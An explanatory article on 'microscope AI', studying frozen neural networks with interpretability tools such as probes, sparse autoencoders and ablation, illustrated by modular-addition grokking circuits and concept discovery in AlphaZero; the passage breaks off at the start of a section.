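# Studying Frozen AI Models for Scientific Insight Instead of Letting Them Act

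## What it means to study a model instead of letting it act

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. During training, a program changes the weights step by step until the network does well at a task, such as predicting the next word of a text or the shape of a protein. People then usually use the network to answer questions, or have another program turn its outputs into actions. Researchers can instead stop the training, examine what the network computes inside, and try to learn something new about the data it was trained on. AI safety researchers call this practice microscope AI.

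*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) compares studying a trained model with older ways of getting knowledge from data, such as statistical analysis or models simple enough to read directly. Those methods build in the analyst's prior assumptions, typically assume linear relationships between variables, and cannot handle very large data sets that mix several kinds of measurement. Neural networks can handle such data, but for a long time nobody could read the patterns they found. Methods for reading these patterns come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks.

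The idea is older than the name. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, set it out in a blog post while the field was still small: Olah (2015), in *Visualizing Representations*, argued that people could use networks as instruments for looking at data. The term itself comes from *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), a post in which the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gave his own interpretation of long exchanges with Olah. Microscopes come last there among four ways in which interpretability might help with safety, in Olah's order of importance, and Olah doubted that they could compete with agents. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, then gave the proposal its standard form, in two steps:

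1. Train a predictive model on data that you want to understand, and check with transparency tools (methods for seeing inside a network) that the model does not itself search for outputs that serve some objective. Hubinger's term for a model that does is a mesa-optimiser.
2. Use the same tools to find out what the model learned about the data, and let that understanding guide human decisions.

The check in the first step supports Hubinger's safety argument, and a biologist can study a protein model without it. In the second step, people decide how to act on the insights, whereas the 2019 version also allowed insights to inform actions "in some automated way". Automating that step would bring back much of what the proposal was meant to avoid.

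### Three uses of one network

Suppose a hospital trains a network on years of patient records to predict how an infection will develop. People could then use the same weights in three ways. The hospital could connect the network to an infusion pump and add a rule that raises the dose whenever the predicted risk passes a threshold. Together, the network and the rule would be an agent, because they would change the patient's treatment without anyone deciding on it. A doctor could instead enter a patient's values and read the forecast, using the network as an oracle or a tool. A researcher could study how the network computes its forecasts, and might find that it tracks a combination of blood values nobody had considered.

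Olah's example is Google Translate. A user types a sentence and receives a translation, so the service works as an oracle. To translate well, the network must have learned a great deal about the grammar and idiom of both languages, but the user sees none of it directly. The corresponding microscope would be an interface to that knowledge. Scientists with no stake in the safety debate make the same complaint about oracles. ELLIS's *AI to accelerate scientific discovery workshop*, a text from a European network of AI researchers, compares current black-box models to oracles with vast stores of knowledge and says they fall short as scientific tools because the reasoning behind their predictions stays hidden.

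### Frozen, unconnected, limited

A frozen model is a trained network whose weights no longer change while people study it. Researchers can still feed it inputs and record what it computes. They can do this as often as they like, and they can alter one part and run the same input again, which is more than most biological experiments allow.

A network with frozen weights can still act, for example by steering a robot. To act, it needs an acting policy, which is a rule that turns a model's outputs into actions in an environment. In the hospital example, the acting policy is the one-line dose rule, and unplugging the pump does not change the network. The policy can also be part of the network. In reinforcement learning, which trains a network by rewarding the results of its actions, the outputs are already choices of what to do.

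A model can be "capability-limited" in two senses. It may be able to do little because it is small or was trained on narrow material, and removing that limit takes a larger model or more training. STEM AI, a neighbouring proposal in Hubinger's paper, would train a model purely on abstract science, engineering and mathematics so that it never learns to model people. A very able model may also be limited because its operators withhold tools, memory or an internet connection, a limit that somebody with access to the surrounding software can remove in an afternoon. Microscope AI requires neither kind of limit. Hubinger has powerful predictors in mind, and a model that predicts badly has presumably learned little worth studying.

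Some real cases fit the definition only in part. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned to choose winning moves, whereas Hubinger's first step is to train a model to predict a data set. Sharkey and colleagues still list extracting new chess concepts from AlphaZero as an example of microscope AI. With the weights frozen and no game in progress, researchers can examine it much as they would any other network. But whatever they find there developed through training to win, and a network whose sole purpose is to select actions seems less likely to pass a check for internal search.

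A chat model without tools is a different kind of borderline case. It takes no actions through software, but a person may act on its replies. Because the knowledge comes from its output, it serves as an oracle. It becomes a microscope when researchers study its internals. Reading the reasoning that many chat models write before an answer does not count as studying the internals because, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, such a method makes no direct use of them, and the written reasoning is not entirely faithful to how the model reaches its decision. By that standard, one of their own examples of microscope AI is doubtful. In that example, a language model turned psychology articles into a graph of causal claims, and researchers derived new hypotheses from the graph, which sounds closer to consulting an oracle.

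### The model and the world

Olah compared looking into a network to looking through a telescope. A telescope turns the sky into something people can see, and a network turns data into a more accessible form. People can learn about the telescope this way, he wrote, but "the really remarkable thing is what one learns about the stars". He added that a scratch on the lens is highly visible, and that most of what people learn about networks this way comes from unexpected behaviour.

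In one example from his post, Olah examined a network that translates English into French in two stages. The first half reads the English sentence word by word and condenses it into a list of numbers, which the second half uses to write the French. He plotted the lists for many sentences so that similar lists lay close together, and found that the sentences grouped mainly by their first word. He suggested that the network may emphasise the information it needs to write the first French word, since that is its next step. The later words may also be easier to produce because each can build on the one before. Under either explanation, the grouping teaches us something about the translation network but almost nothing about French.

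Another example in the same post led to a finding about the data. Andrew Dai, Quoc Le and Greg Corrado at Google had used a network to give every article in the English Wikipedia a list of numbers, and Olah plotted a random sample of them. Regions for sports, music, films, species and science took up most of the map. The size of the sports region surprised him until he considered that individual athletes, teams, stadiums and seasons often have their own articles. Anyone can check this finding by counting articles. It is weak evidence of sport's place in the world, because the number of articles also depends on the habits of Wikipedia's editors.

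Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish two senses of discovery. In the first, researchers study the network itself. *Zoom In* (2020), an essay from Olah's group at OpenAI, took this view when it compared a neural network to an organism in biology, about which researchers can make claims and try to falsify them. In the second sense, researchers use the network to learn about the domain that its data came from. Hu and colleagues hold that a mechanism found in a model is at first only a source of hypotheses about that domain, because a network may predict correctly through computations quite unlike the process that produced the data. Support for those hypotheses has to come from new data sets, experiments or measurements, where possible without involving the model.

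Olah had gone further in 2015, writing that understanding a model has to imply understanding the data it works on. His position is closer to that of Hu and colleagues than it looks, since he wrote about the data and they write about the world behind it. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, are more sceptical than either. They hold that interpretability is about interpreting the model and not the world. They point to models of single cells whose internal circuits reflect which genes are active together rather than which gene regulates which, and to models that predict planetary orbits accurately without having learned Newton's mechanics. They conclude that explanatory structure cannot simply be extracted after training and that the training itself must encourage it. That seems too strong given the evidence they cite, which also includes protein models in which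 researchers found features for well-established concepts such as binding sites, even though the training did nothing to encourage them.

Reliability is how well a model's predictions match what happens, and faithfulness is how well an explanation of the model matches what it computes. A model can be reliable, and an explanation of it faithful, even if nature works differently. For example, a model might predict the planets' orbits correctly using a shortcut that doesn't reflect the underlying physics, and researchers might explain that shortcut accurately.

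### The basic tools

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the list produced by the layer before it. In Olah's simplest example, 784 numbers describe an image of a handwritten digit, and a single middle layer of a hundred units transforms them. Images of different digits are mixed together at the input and much better separated after that layer. A layer's activations are the numbers it computes for one input, which *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes as "the combination of neurons firing in response to a particular input".

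Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, but four are enough to show the principle. Say that a network reads a sentence about football, and one layer computes the activation vector (2, 0, 1, −1). A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen quantity off such vectors, here whether the sentence is about sport. To train it, researchers need many sentences that somebody has already labelled. Suppose training yields the probe weights (0.5, 1, 1, 0) and a constant of −1. The probe multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results and then adds the constant:

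0.5 × 2 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 0 × (−1) − 1 = 1

If the score is positive, the probe classifies the sentence as being about sport. A sentence about cooking whose activations are (0, 1, −1, 3) gets a score of −1, so the probe classifies it as not about sport. The list (0.5, 1, 1, 0) is also a direction in the space of possible activations. A direction that represents one concept is called a concept vector.

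Probes find only what researchers thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works without labels. It is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary, which it learns from many examples. The football vector might come out as

(2, 0, 1, −1) = 2 × (1, 0, 0, −0.5) + 1 × (0, 0, 1, 0)

with every other item in the dictionary at zero. Each item is a feature. (The word also serves more loosely for any direction in activation space that has a meaning.) Researchers look at the inputs on which a feature is strongest and try to guess what it stands for. The guess remains a hypothesis. Sharkey and colleagues warn that people can find plausible meanings even for arbitrarily chosen directions.

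None of this shows that the network uses what the researchers have found. To test that, they have to intervene in the network. In an ablation, they remove a component or direction, for instance by setting the third number of the football vector to zero, and then run the rest of the network. In steering, they add a vector. If they add the sport direction to the cooking sentence, the activations become (0.5, 2, 0, 3) and the probe's score rises from −1 to 1.25. The arithmetic guarantees this rise whether or not the network uses the direction, so the researchers have to check what the later layers do, for example whether a language model now continues the recipe with a remark about a match.

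A related method, patching, replaces an activation with the corresponding one from a different input. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a language model completing "the capital of France is". Researchers insert activations from the same sentence about Italy, one component at a time, and see which ones shift the answer from Paris towards Rome. This locates the components that matter for the difference between the two sentences, but not where the network represents what the sentences share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. A circuit is a group of components that together carry out one computation.

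### Who does this work

Studying a model for scientific insight requires expertise in machine learning and interpretability, and enough knowledge of the subject to recognise that a pattern is new and important. Few fields have people with all three, which Sharkey and colleagues gave as the reason most scientists could not use microscope AI in 2025. Their examples nonetheless range well beyond computer science. In one, researchers trained an image network on defendants' mugshots and judges' decisions to find out how facial features affect judgments. In another, researchers analysed a network that predicts protein expression in immune cells and found visible cell features that nobody had described.

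Scientists took up the idea largely independently of AI safety. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) held a workshop, *ML Interpretability for Scientific Discovery*, in the same year as Hubinger's paper. Its organisers mentioned networks that predict cardiovascular risk from images of the retina. A 2025 workshop at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, covered applications in weather and climate, healthcare and materials science. In May 2026, researchers met in Berlin for four days to discuss how explaining models that predict accurately could lead to scientific insight (BIFOLD, *Photo recap*, 2026). The wider field of mechanistic interpretability is still modest in size. Its workshop at the 2025 NeurIPS conference drew over 600 people, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*.

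NeurIPS has separate workshops for the two kinds of discovery in its December 2026 programme. *Interpretability as a Science* (2026) is about understanding language models themselves. *Interpretability for Discovery* (2026), held two days later, is about finding new knowledge in AI models, and its contributors include about forty groups, among them Hu and colleagues.

Sharkey and colleagues expected automation to open the method to more scientists, and some of that work has begun. *Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI system for research into the mechanisms inside networks. Its developers gave it a structured database drawn from about 13,000 interpretability studies and another covering 43 million papers from 26 disciplines. Three people checked a hundred records from the interpretability database and found more than 90% of them accurate. That check does not show whether such a system can tell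 a new fact of cell biology from an artefact of the model, a harder task that still seems to require a biologist.

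## Modular addition: a small network explained almost completely

Modular addition is addition that starts again at zero when it reaches a fixed number, called the modulus. Hours on a 12-hour clock work this way, so a three-hour meeting that starts at ten ends at one. Small networks trained on this task are probably the best-understood trained networks. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gave the first detailed account of the algorithm inside one. Later researchers have filled a gap in that account and disputed part of it.

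### From numbers to angles

Nanda and colleagues used the prime 113 as the modulus, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers. They trained on 30% of the pairs and tested on the rest. The network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, but with a single layer. It receives the numbers as 113 unrelated symbols, so it has to learn even that 57 comes after 56. An embedding turns each input number into a list of 128 values. Four attention heads, which move information between positions in the input, combine the two lists. A block of 512 neurons processes the result, and each neuron passes on its input if it is positive and otherwise gives zero, a rule called ReLU. The last weights give each candidate answer from 0 to 112 a score, or logit, and the network's answer is the candidate with the highest score.

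The trained network places the numbers on circles. For a frequency k, it puts the number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, so that counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle k times. The algorithm has three steps:

1. The embedding represents a and b by the cosines and sines of their angles, at several frequencies at once.
2. The attention heads and neurons compute the cosine and sine of the combined angle, using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb), and sin(wa + wb) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).
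3. For each candidate c, the last weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, and add up the results over the frequencies.

Take 5 + 4 with a modulus of 7. The answer is 2, because 9 is 2 more than 7. At frequency 1 each number is 51.4 degrees further round than the last. The number 5 sits at 257.1 degrees (cosine −0.22, sine −0.97) and 4 at 205.7 degrees (cosine −0.90, sine −0.43). The identities give

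cosine: (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22

sine: (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97

These values belong to the angle 102.9 degrees, where 2 sits. The scores of all the candidates, at each frequency that a modulus of 7 allows, are:

| Candidate | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
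| 0 and 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Each frequency gives high scores to different wrong answers, and these near misses cancel when the network adds the scores. With a modulus of 113, any single frequency would give the closest wrong answer a score of 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer, so a network that used only one frequency would have almost no margin for error.

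### Testing the explanation

The first evidence came from the weights. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies, to the embedding. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had appreciable strength, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The weights from the neurons to the scores had the same structure. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of these five key frequencies, accounted for nearly all of those weights. Along these directions, the cosine and sine of the combined angle explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activations.

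A pattern this regular is unlikely to arise by chance, and ablation can test whether the network uses it, as the example with modulus 7 shows. A network turns its scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. With all three frequencies, the right answer gets a probability of 0.85. The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of that probability, here 0.17. Deleting frequency 3 raises the loss to 0.53, and deleting frequency 2 as well raises it to 1.18. The right answer, 2, still scores highest after both deletions, so a count of right answers would miss the damage that the loss reveals. With all three frequencies gone, every candidate scores zero and the loss is 1.95, the same as for a blind guess.

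In the real network, a blind guess among 113 answers would have a loss of 4.73. Nanda and colleagues made these changes with the weights otherwise fixed:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with fitted trigonometric formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
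| Remove the ten directions from the neurons' activations | 5.27 |

Deleting any one key frequency from the scores raised the loss significantly, while deleting any other frequency did not. Deleting everything except the key frequencies improved the network, presumably because the rest was noise left over from earlier in training. Removing the ten directions made the network perform worse than random guessing. Other training runs, with different primes, depths and amounts of data, gave broadly similar results.

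These tests establish which quantities the network relies on, but not how the 512 neurons compute the products in the second step. The paper's abstract nonetheless describes the algorithm as "fully" reverse engineered.

### Sudden generalisation

Early in training, the network answered every training pair correctly but failed on most of the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This delayed jump is called grokking. From the outside, it looks as if the network suddenly learns the rule.

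Nanda and colleagues examined the weights at successive points in training. At each point they computed the loss with only the five final frequencies kept, and the loss on the training pairs with only those five removed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs without using the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing them raised the training loss more and more, so the circular algorithm was already taking over, but performance on unseen pairs stayed flat. That performance improved sharply in the next few thousand passes, as the memorised answers faded and stopped interfering. They attribute the change to weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every training step. The circular algorithm needs smaller weights than a memorised table, so weight decay favours it. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar pressure,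 and with enough training data the delay disappeared.

The jump was therefore the late, visible part of a gradual process. But the researchers could measure that process only because they already knew which five frequencies the finished network would use. They also could not predict when the jump would happen.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains where the frequencies come from, using a simpler network without attention and a modulus of 23. At the start of training, each neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. The frequencies then grow at different rates, and the one with the best starting values comes to dominate the neuron. He, Wang and colleagues too divide grokking into three stages, and they find that weight decay removes the other frequencies. The network first memorised the pairs that appeared in the training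 data in both orders, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3. While it did so, its accuracy on training pairs that appeared in only one order fell to zero.

### Clocks and pizzas

Networks can also add without the circular algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers with modulus 59. They called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock and found a different one, the Pizza, in networks whose attention they had fixed to weight both inputs equally. The Clock requires multiplication, and these networks cannot use attention to multiply.

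The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. In the example with modulus 7, the midpoint between 5 and 4 lies inside the circle at 231.4 degrees. The numbers 0 and 2 also add up to 2, and their midpoint lies on the opposite side, at 51.4 degrees. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on. Doubling the angle does this, because 2 × 231.4 and 2 × 51.4 degrees both come to 102.9 degrees on the circle, the position of the answer, 2.

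This algorithm gives the right answer a lower score when the two numbers lie almost opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. The midpoint of 5 and 4 is 0.90 from the centre, but the midpoint of 3 and 6, which also add up to 2, is only 0.22 from it. At frequency 2, the midpoint of 3 and 6 is 0.90 from the centre, which is one reason to combine several circles. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

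The weakness also helps to identify the algorithm, because the score for the right answer depends on how far apart the inputs are in a Pizza network but should not in a Clock network. For the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. Both kinds of network answered every sum correctly, so checking their answers could not have told them apart. Which algorithm a network learned depended on its width and on how much attention the researchers allowed. Deeper networks often learned something else. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and about 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, passed the test for circular embeddings, though the test was strict.

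The Pizza network also provided a way into the part that Nanda and colleagues had left unexplained. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, showed how its neurons double the angle. Each neuron has its own offset φ, and the offsets are spread almost evenly round the circle. Adding up the neurons' contributions approximates an integral in the way that thin rectangles approximate the area under a curve:

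∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π.

The right-hand side is the score from the third step of the Clock. Yip and colleagues confirmed the pattern in another 150 transformers. They also used it to bound the neurons' error without running the network on every pair, which is a more demanding test than fitting a formula to its outputs.

He and colleagues tested a similar explanation by replacing the ReLU function in a trained network. The network still got every sum right with the absolute value or the square, but its accuracy fell to 3.6%, slightly below chance, with the cube. These results fit the explanation, in which only the part of ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike contributes to the answer.

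### One algorithm or several

If small networks trained on the same task learn unrelated algorithms, explaining one network helps little with the next, so several groups have asked whether the algorithms have something in common. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposed that they all approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, remainders can identify a number when the modulus splits into factors with no common divisor. For the modulus 91 = 7 × 13, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime modulus has no such factors, but groups of nearby numbers can take the place of remainders. At each frequency, a neuron is active for a group of numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle, and the answer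 is the number where the groups from different frequencies overlap.

McCracken and colleagues found neurons of this type in networks with and without attention, from one to four layers deep. Their theory predicts that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and it did in networks with learned embeddings. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that match its factors.

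The proposal unites the Clock and the Pizza by describing both more coarsely. The paper compares this shared description to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. The description is enough to know what to look for in a new network. It is not enough to predict which sums will fail first if the network is damaged, since that depends on whether the score varies with the distance between the inputs.

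In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) went further, concluding that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. They compared 703 trained networks of each of four designs and found that those supposed to contain Clocks were nearly identical to those supposed to contain Pizzas. Even a Clock network that they downloaded from Zhong and colleagues had the disc of midpoints in the inputs to its neurons. The conclusion that Clocks do not occur naturally is hard to reconcile with the original analysis, in which two of the four attention heads already computed approximate products of sines and cosines. It fits better with Yip and colleagues' earlier finding that the scores of Pizza networks look more like a Clock's than they should, because additional circles at double the frequency make up for the weak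 pairs.

The structure a network learns also depends on how it receives the two numbers. When a network received them side by side instead of added together, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a doughnut-shaped surface in place of the disc. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) also supplied the inputs side by side, and found the circular algorithm but no Pizza under every training method that led to grokking. The algorithm took up the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 first-layer neurons with standard training, and about 254 with a method that evened out the training signal between neurons. So even when two networks share an algorithm, a list of the neurons involved may reflect the training method more than the task.

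There is good evidence that networks that represent numbers by simple waves learn solutions from a common family. It is less clear how the theory applies to the many networks in which Zhong and colleagues found lines or more complicated curves.

### What made the case tractable

The network was small enough for researchers to examine every neuron and run all 12,769 inputs. Each input had exactly one right answer, so they could measure the effect of any change precisely. They also knew the relevant mathematics, and a related task shows how much this mattered. Networks can learn modular multiplication too, but under the usual Fourier transform their weights contain all frequencies at once, and earlier work suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the choice of transform. With a modulus of 7, every number from 1 to 6 is the remainder of a power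 of 3: for example, 3² leaves 2 and 3³ leaves 6. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents and get 3⁵, which leaves 5. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, the weights become simple again, and the algorithm turns out to be addition on a circle. Researchers who did not know about these exponents would not have seen this structure. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that some other modular operations may have no such formula.

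Parts of the result carry over to larger models. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that researchers have found language models, including Llama-3.1-8B, representing numbers on several circles when they do ordinary addition. The method is harder to apply to larger models. Nanda and colleagues needed much manual work to explain one circuit, and larger models contain many circuits that operate together. Nobody can run such a model on every possible input, and many of its tasks have no single right answer. Nanda and colleagues could also recognise the algorithm because mathematicians had known its identities for centuries, and they learned how a network adds but nothing new about addition. A scientist looking for an unknown regularity in a model of proteins or patients has no such formula to compare it with.

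## Chess: teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

Chess players have no formula for good play, but over centuries they have developed concepts that researchers can look for in a network. A network might also contain knowledge that no player has, because chess programs have been stronger than the best humans for decades. Researchers at DeepMind first looked for human concepts in their chess program AlphaZero. They later looked for new knowledge in it and tried to teach this to four grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess.

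### A network that never saw a human game

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search procedure. The network takes the current position and the seven before it, and outputs a probability for every possible next move and an estimate of the game's result. The search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, explores possible continuations and runs the network on the positions it reaches. During training, AlphaZero played against itself, simulating 800 continuations for each move. The training program adjusted the network's weights to bring its outputs closer to the search's move probabilities and the actual results. AlphaZero then used the improved network to play the next games.

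Programmers had built human chess knowledge into older engines such as Deep Blue. AlphaZero's network started from random weights and never saw a human game, so any human concept in it must have developed through self-play.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, followed this development over a million training steps. They saved copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training and studied each as a frozen model, without the search. The main body of the network has 20 layers with 16,384 activations each.

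### Fitting and scoring a probe

McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position. A simple rule gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. A more complicated one, mobility, compares how freely the two sides' pieces can move. They took many of these rules from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that uses them to evaluate positions, and wrote 116 more. A computer could apply the rules to label as many positions as they needed.

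For most concepts, they took 100,000 positions from a database of human games, ran them through a checkpoint and recorded the activations of one layer. The probe is again a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and fitting it means finding the weights w and the constant b that minimise

average of (w · z + b − c)² + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

where z stands for the activations and c for the true value of the concept. The first part measures the probe's error. The second part makes every weight other than zero costly, and the number λ sets how costly. Under this penalty, most of the 16,384 weights end up at zero. The probe cannot then assemble a complicated concept by itself and has to rely on a few activations that already carry the information. For yes-or-no concepts, a further function turns the weighted sum into a probability.

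McGrath and colleagues scored each probe on 30,000 other positions. For numerical concepts they used r², which compares the probe's squared errors with those of a guesser who always names the average. Suppose that the mobility scores of four positions are 1, 2, 3 and 6, with an average of 3, and that the probe predicts 1, 3, 3 and 5. The probe's squared errors add up to 2 and the guesser's to 14, so

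r² = 1 − 2/14 = 0.86

For yes-or-no concepts, the score is the share of correct answers, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1. A probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

A probe can score highly just because a concept is easy to compute from the board. McGrath and colleagues therefore fitted the same probes to the raw input and to a network with random weights, and trained other probes to predict random numbers instead of a concept. The number of pieces each player has, for example, was easy to read off at every layer and every stage of training, and even from the input, so its high score isn't evidence that the network learned it.

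### When human concepts appeared

As training progressed, probes could read many human concepts from the network. One was Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, which combines all its other rules. Probes could hardly predict it early in training, but from 64,000 steps onwards, r² was above 0.75 after ten layers. Probes could also tell whether the player to move was in check, could capture the opponent's queen, or was about to be checkmated in one move. Recognizing that checkmate threat requires looking one move ahead, which suggests that the network can look ahead a little without the search.

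Scores for many concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps, about 3% of the way through training, and a second training run showed the same pattern. In the journal version of the study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) fitted a formula that predicts AlphaZero's estimate of a game's result from human concepts alone. Material, the total value of a player's pieces, mattered from early on. King safety, threats and mobility gained substantial weight only at about 32,000 steps. After 128,000 steps, the relative values of the pieces came close to those that beginners learn, such as a queen being worth nine pawns.

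Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and one of the study's authors, reached similar conclusions by examining games between successive checkpoints before he saw the other results. He found that the network evaluated material only crudely at 16,000 training steps but soundly at 32,000, and the 32,000-step version won all 100 games between the two. Later checkpoints differed mainly in how well they handled king safety and judged which attacks would succeed. His agreement with the probes is stronger evidence than another probe would have been, because it is based on AlphaZero's moves rather than its activations.

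The probes could not recover some concepts, most of which involved pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. This may be because the penalty on weights leaves a probe with few of them, so it can track only some of the many pawns on a board. Other concepts, including Stockfish's evaluation of threats, were easiest to read in the early layers and harder to read in later ones. The network may use such information in an intermediate step and then discard it, or it may encode it in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover.

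Even a probe's errors can be informative. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation was furthest off. In 12 of them the probe was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's rules can ignore a capture in progress because a separate part of the engine calculates the exchange to its end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account.

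These results are correlations, so a probe may decode a concept that the network does not use. Training runs also differ, which is a separate problem for anyone hoping to learn chess from AlphaZero. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, many experts consider two replies equally good for Black: a knight move called the Berlin Defence and a small pawn move. Two of four fully trained networks gave the Berlin Defence a probability of about 90%, while the other two gave it less than 8% and strongly favoured the pawn move. Someone who studied only one of these networks might have concluded that one reply was better.

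For most concepts, the probes' scores stopped rising after about the tenth layer. McGrath and colleagues inferred that the later layers either select moves or compute something missing from their list of human concepts. They also split the activations into recurring patterns without using labels, but could not explain most of those in the later layers.

### Searching for concepts without labels

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, set out to find what the human concepts had missed. They call what machines know M and what humans know H, and they look for M−H, the knowledge only machines have. Their example comes from a 2016 game of Go, in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo surprised its opponent, Lee Sedol, and the commentators with move 37. People usually discover such moves by accident, and Schut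 and colleagues wanted a systematic way to find them.

To decide where in the network to look, they compared positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from grandmasters' games. They ran both sets through AlphaZero's network and calculated the rank of the activations at several layers. The rank is the number of independent directions in a set of vectors. The vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), for instance, have a rank of 2, because the third is the sum of the other two. With 17,184 positions in each set, the results were:

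| Layer | Human games | AlphaZero's games |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 |
| 19, the end of the main body | 7,857 | 8,269 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 |
| 23, in the part that selects moves | 6,544 | 6,771 |

Activations from AlphaZero's games have about 5% more independent directions at layer 19 than those from human games, although the input has slightly fewer. Schut and colleagues took this as a sign that layers 19 and 23 may hold concepts that human games lack. But AlphaZero's network learned from its own games, so it may just make finer distinctions among positions like those it was trained on. More independent directions indicate more varied activations, which don't necessarily mean better chess.

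The researchers then chose positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the weaker. The difference in their choices comes from something AlphaZero learned late in training, which is therefore probably difficult.

In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a chosen line of play and several rejected ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept is a direction v in the activations, and that it is more strongly present along the chosen line. They looked for the vector that solves the following problem:

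minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step of the line and for every rejected line

In this formula, z⁺ stands for the activations on the chosen line and z⁻ for those at the same step of a rejected line. Minimising the sum favours a sparse vector, one with few non-zero entries, which is meant to keep out irrelevant information. For a plan meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues left out pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since AlphaZero might have chosen between them arbitrarily.

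A layer with three activations and lines of two moves can serve as an example:

| | Chosen line | Rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| After the first move | (3, 2, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| After the second move | (4, 0, 2) | (2, 1, 1) |

Only the first number is higher on the chosen line both times. Taken literally, the conditions also allow a vector of zeros, so a working version needs a minimum difference. If the difference must be at least 1, the solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0), which gives 1.5 and 2 on the chosen line and 0.5 and 1 on the rejected one.

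A real layer has 16,384 activations, and a single position supplies far fewer conditions, so many vectors satisfy them all. Some of these vectors represent familiar concepts, and others fit only the position they came from. Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove both kinds.

### Could another network learn the concept?

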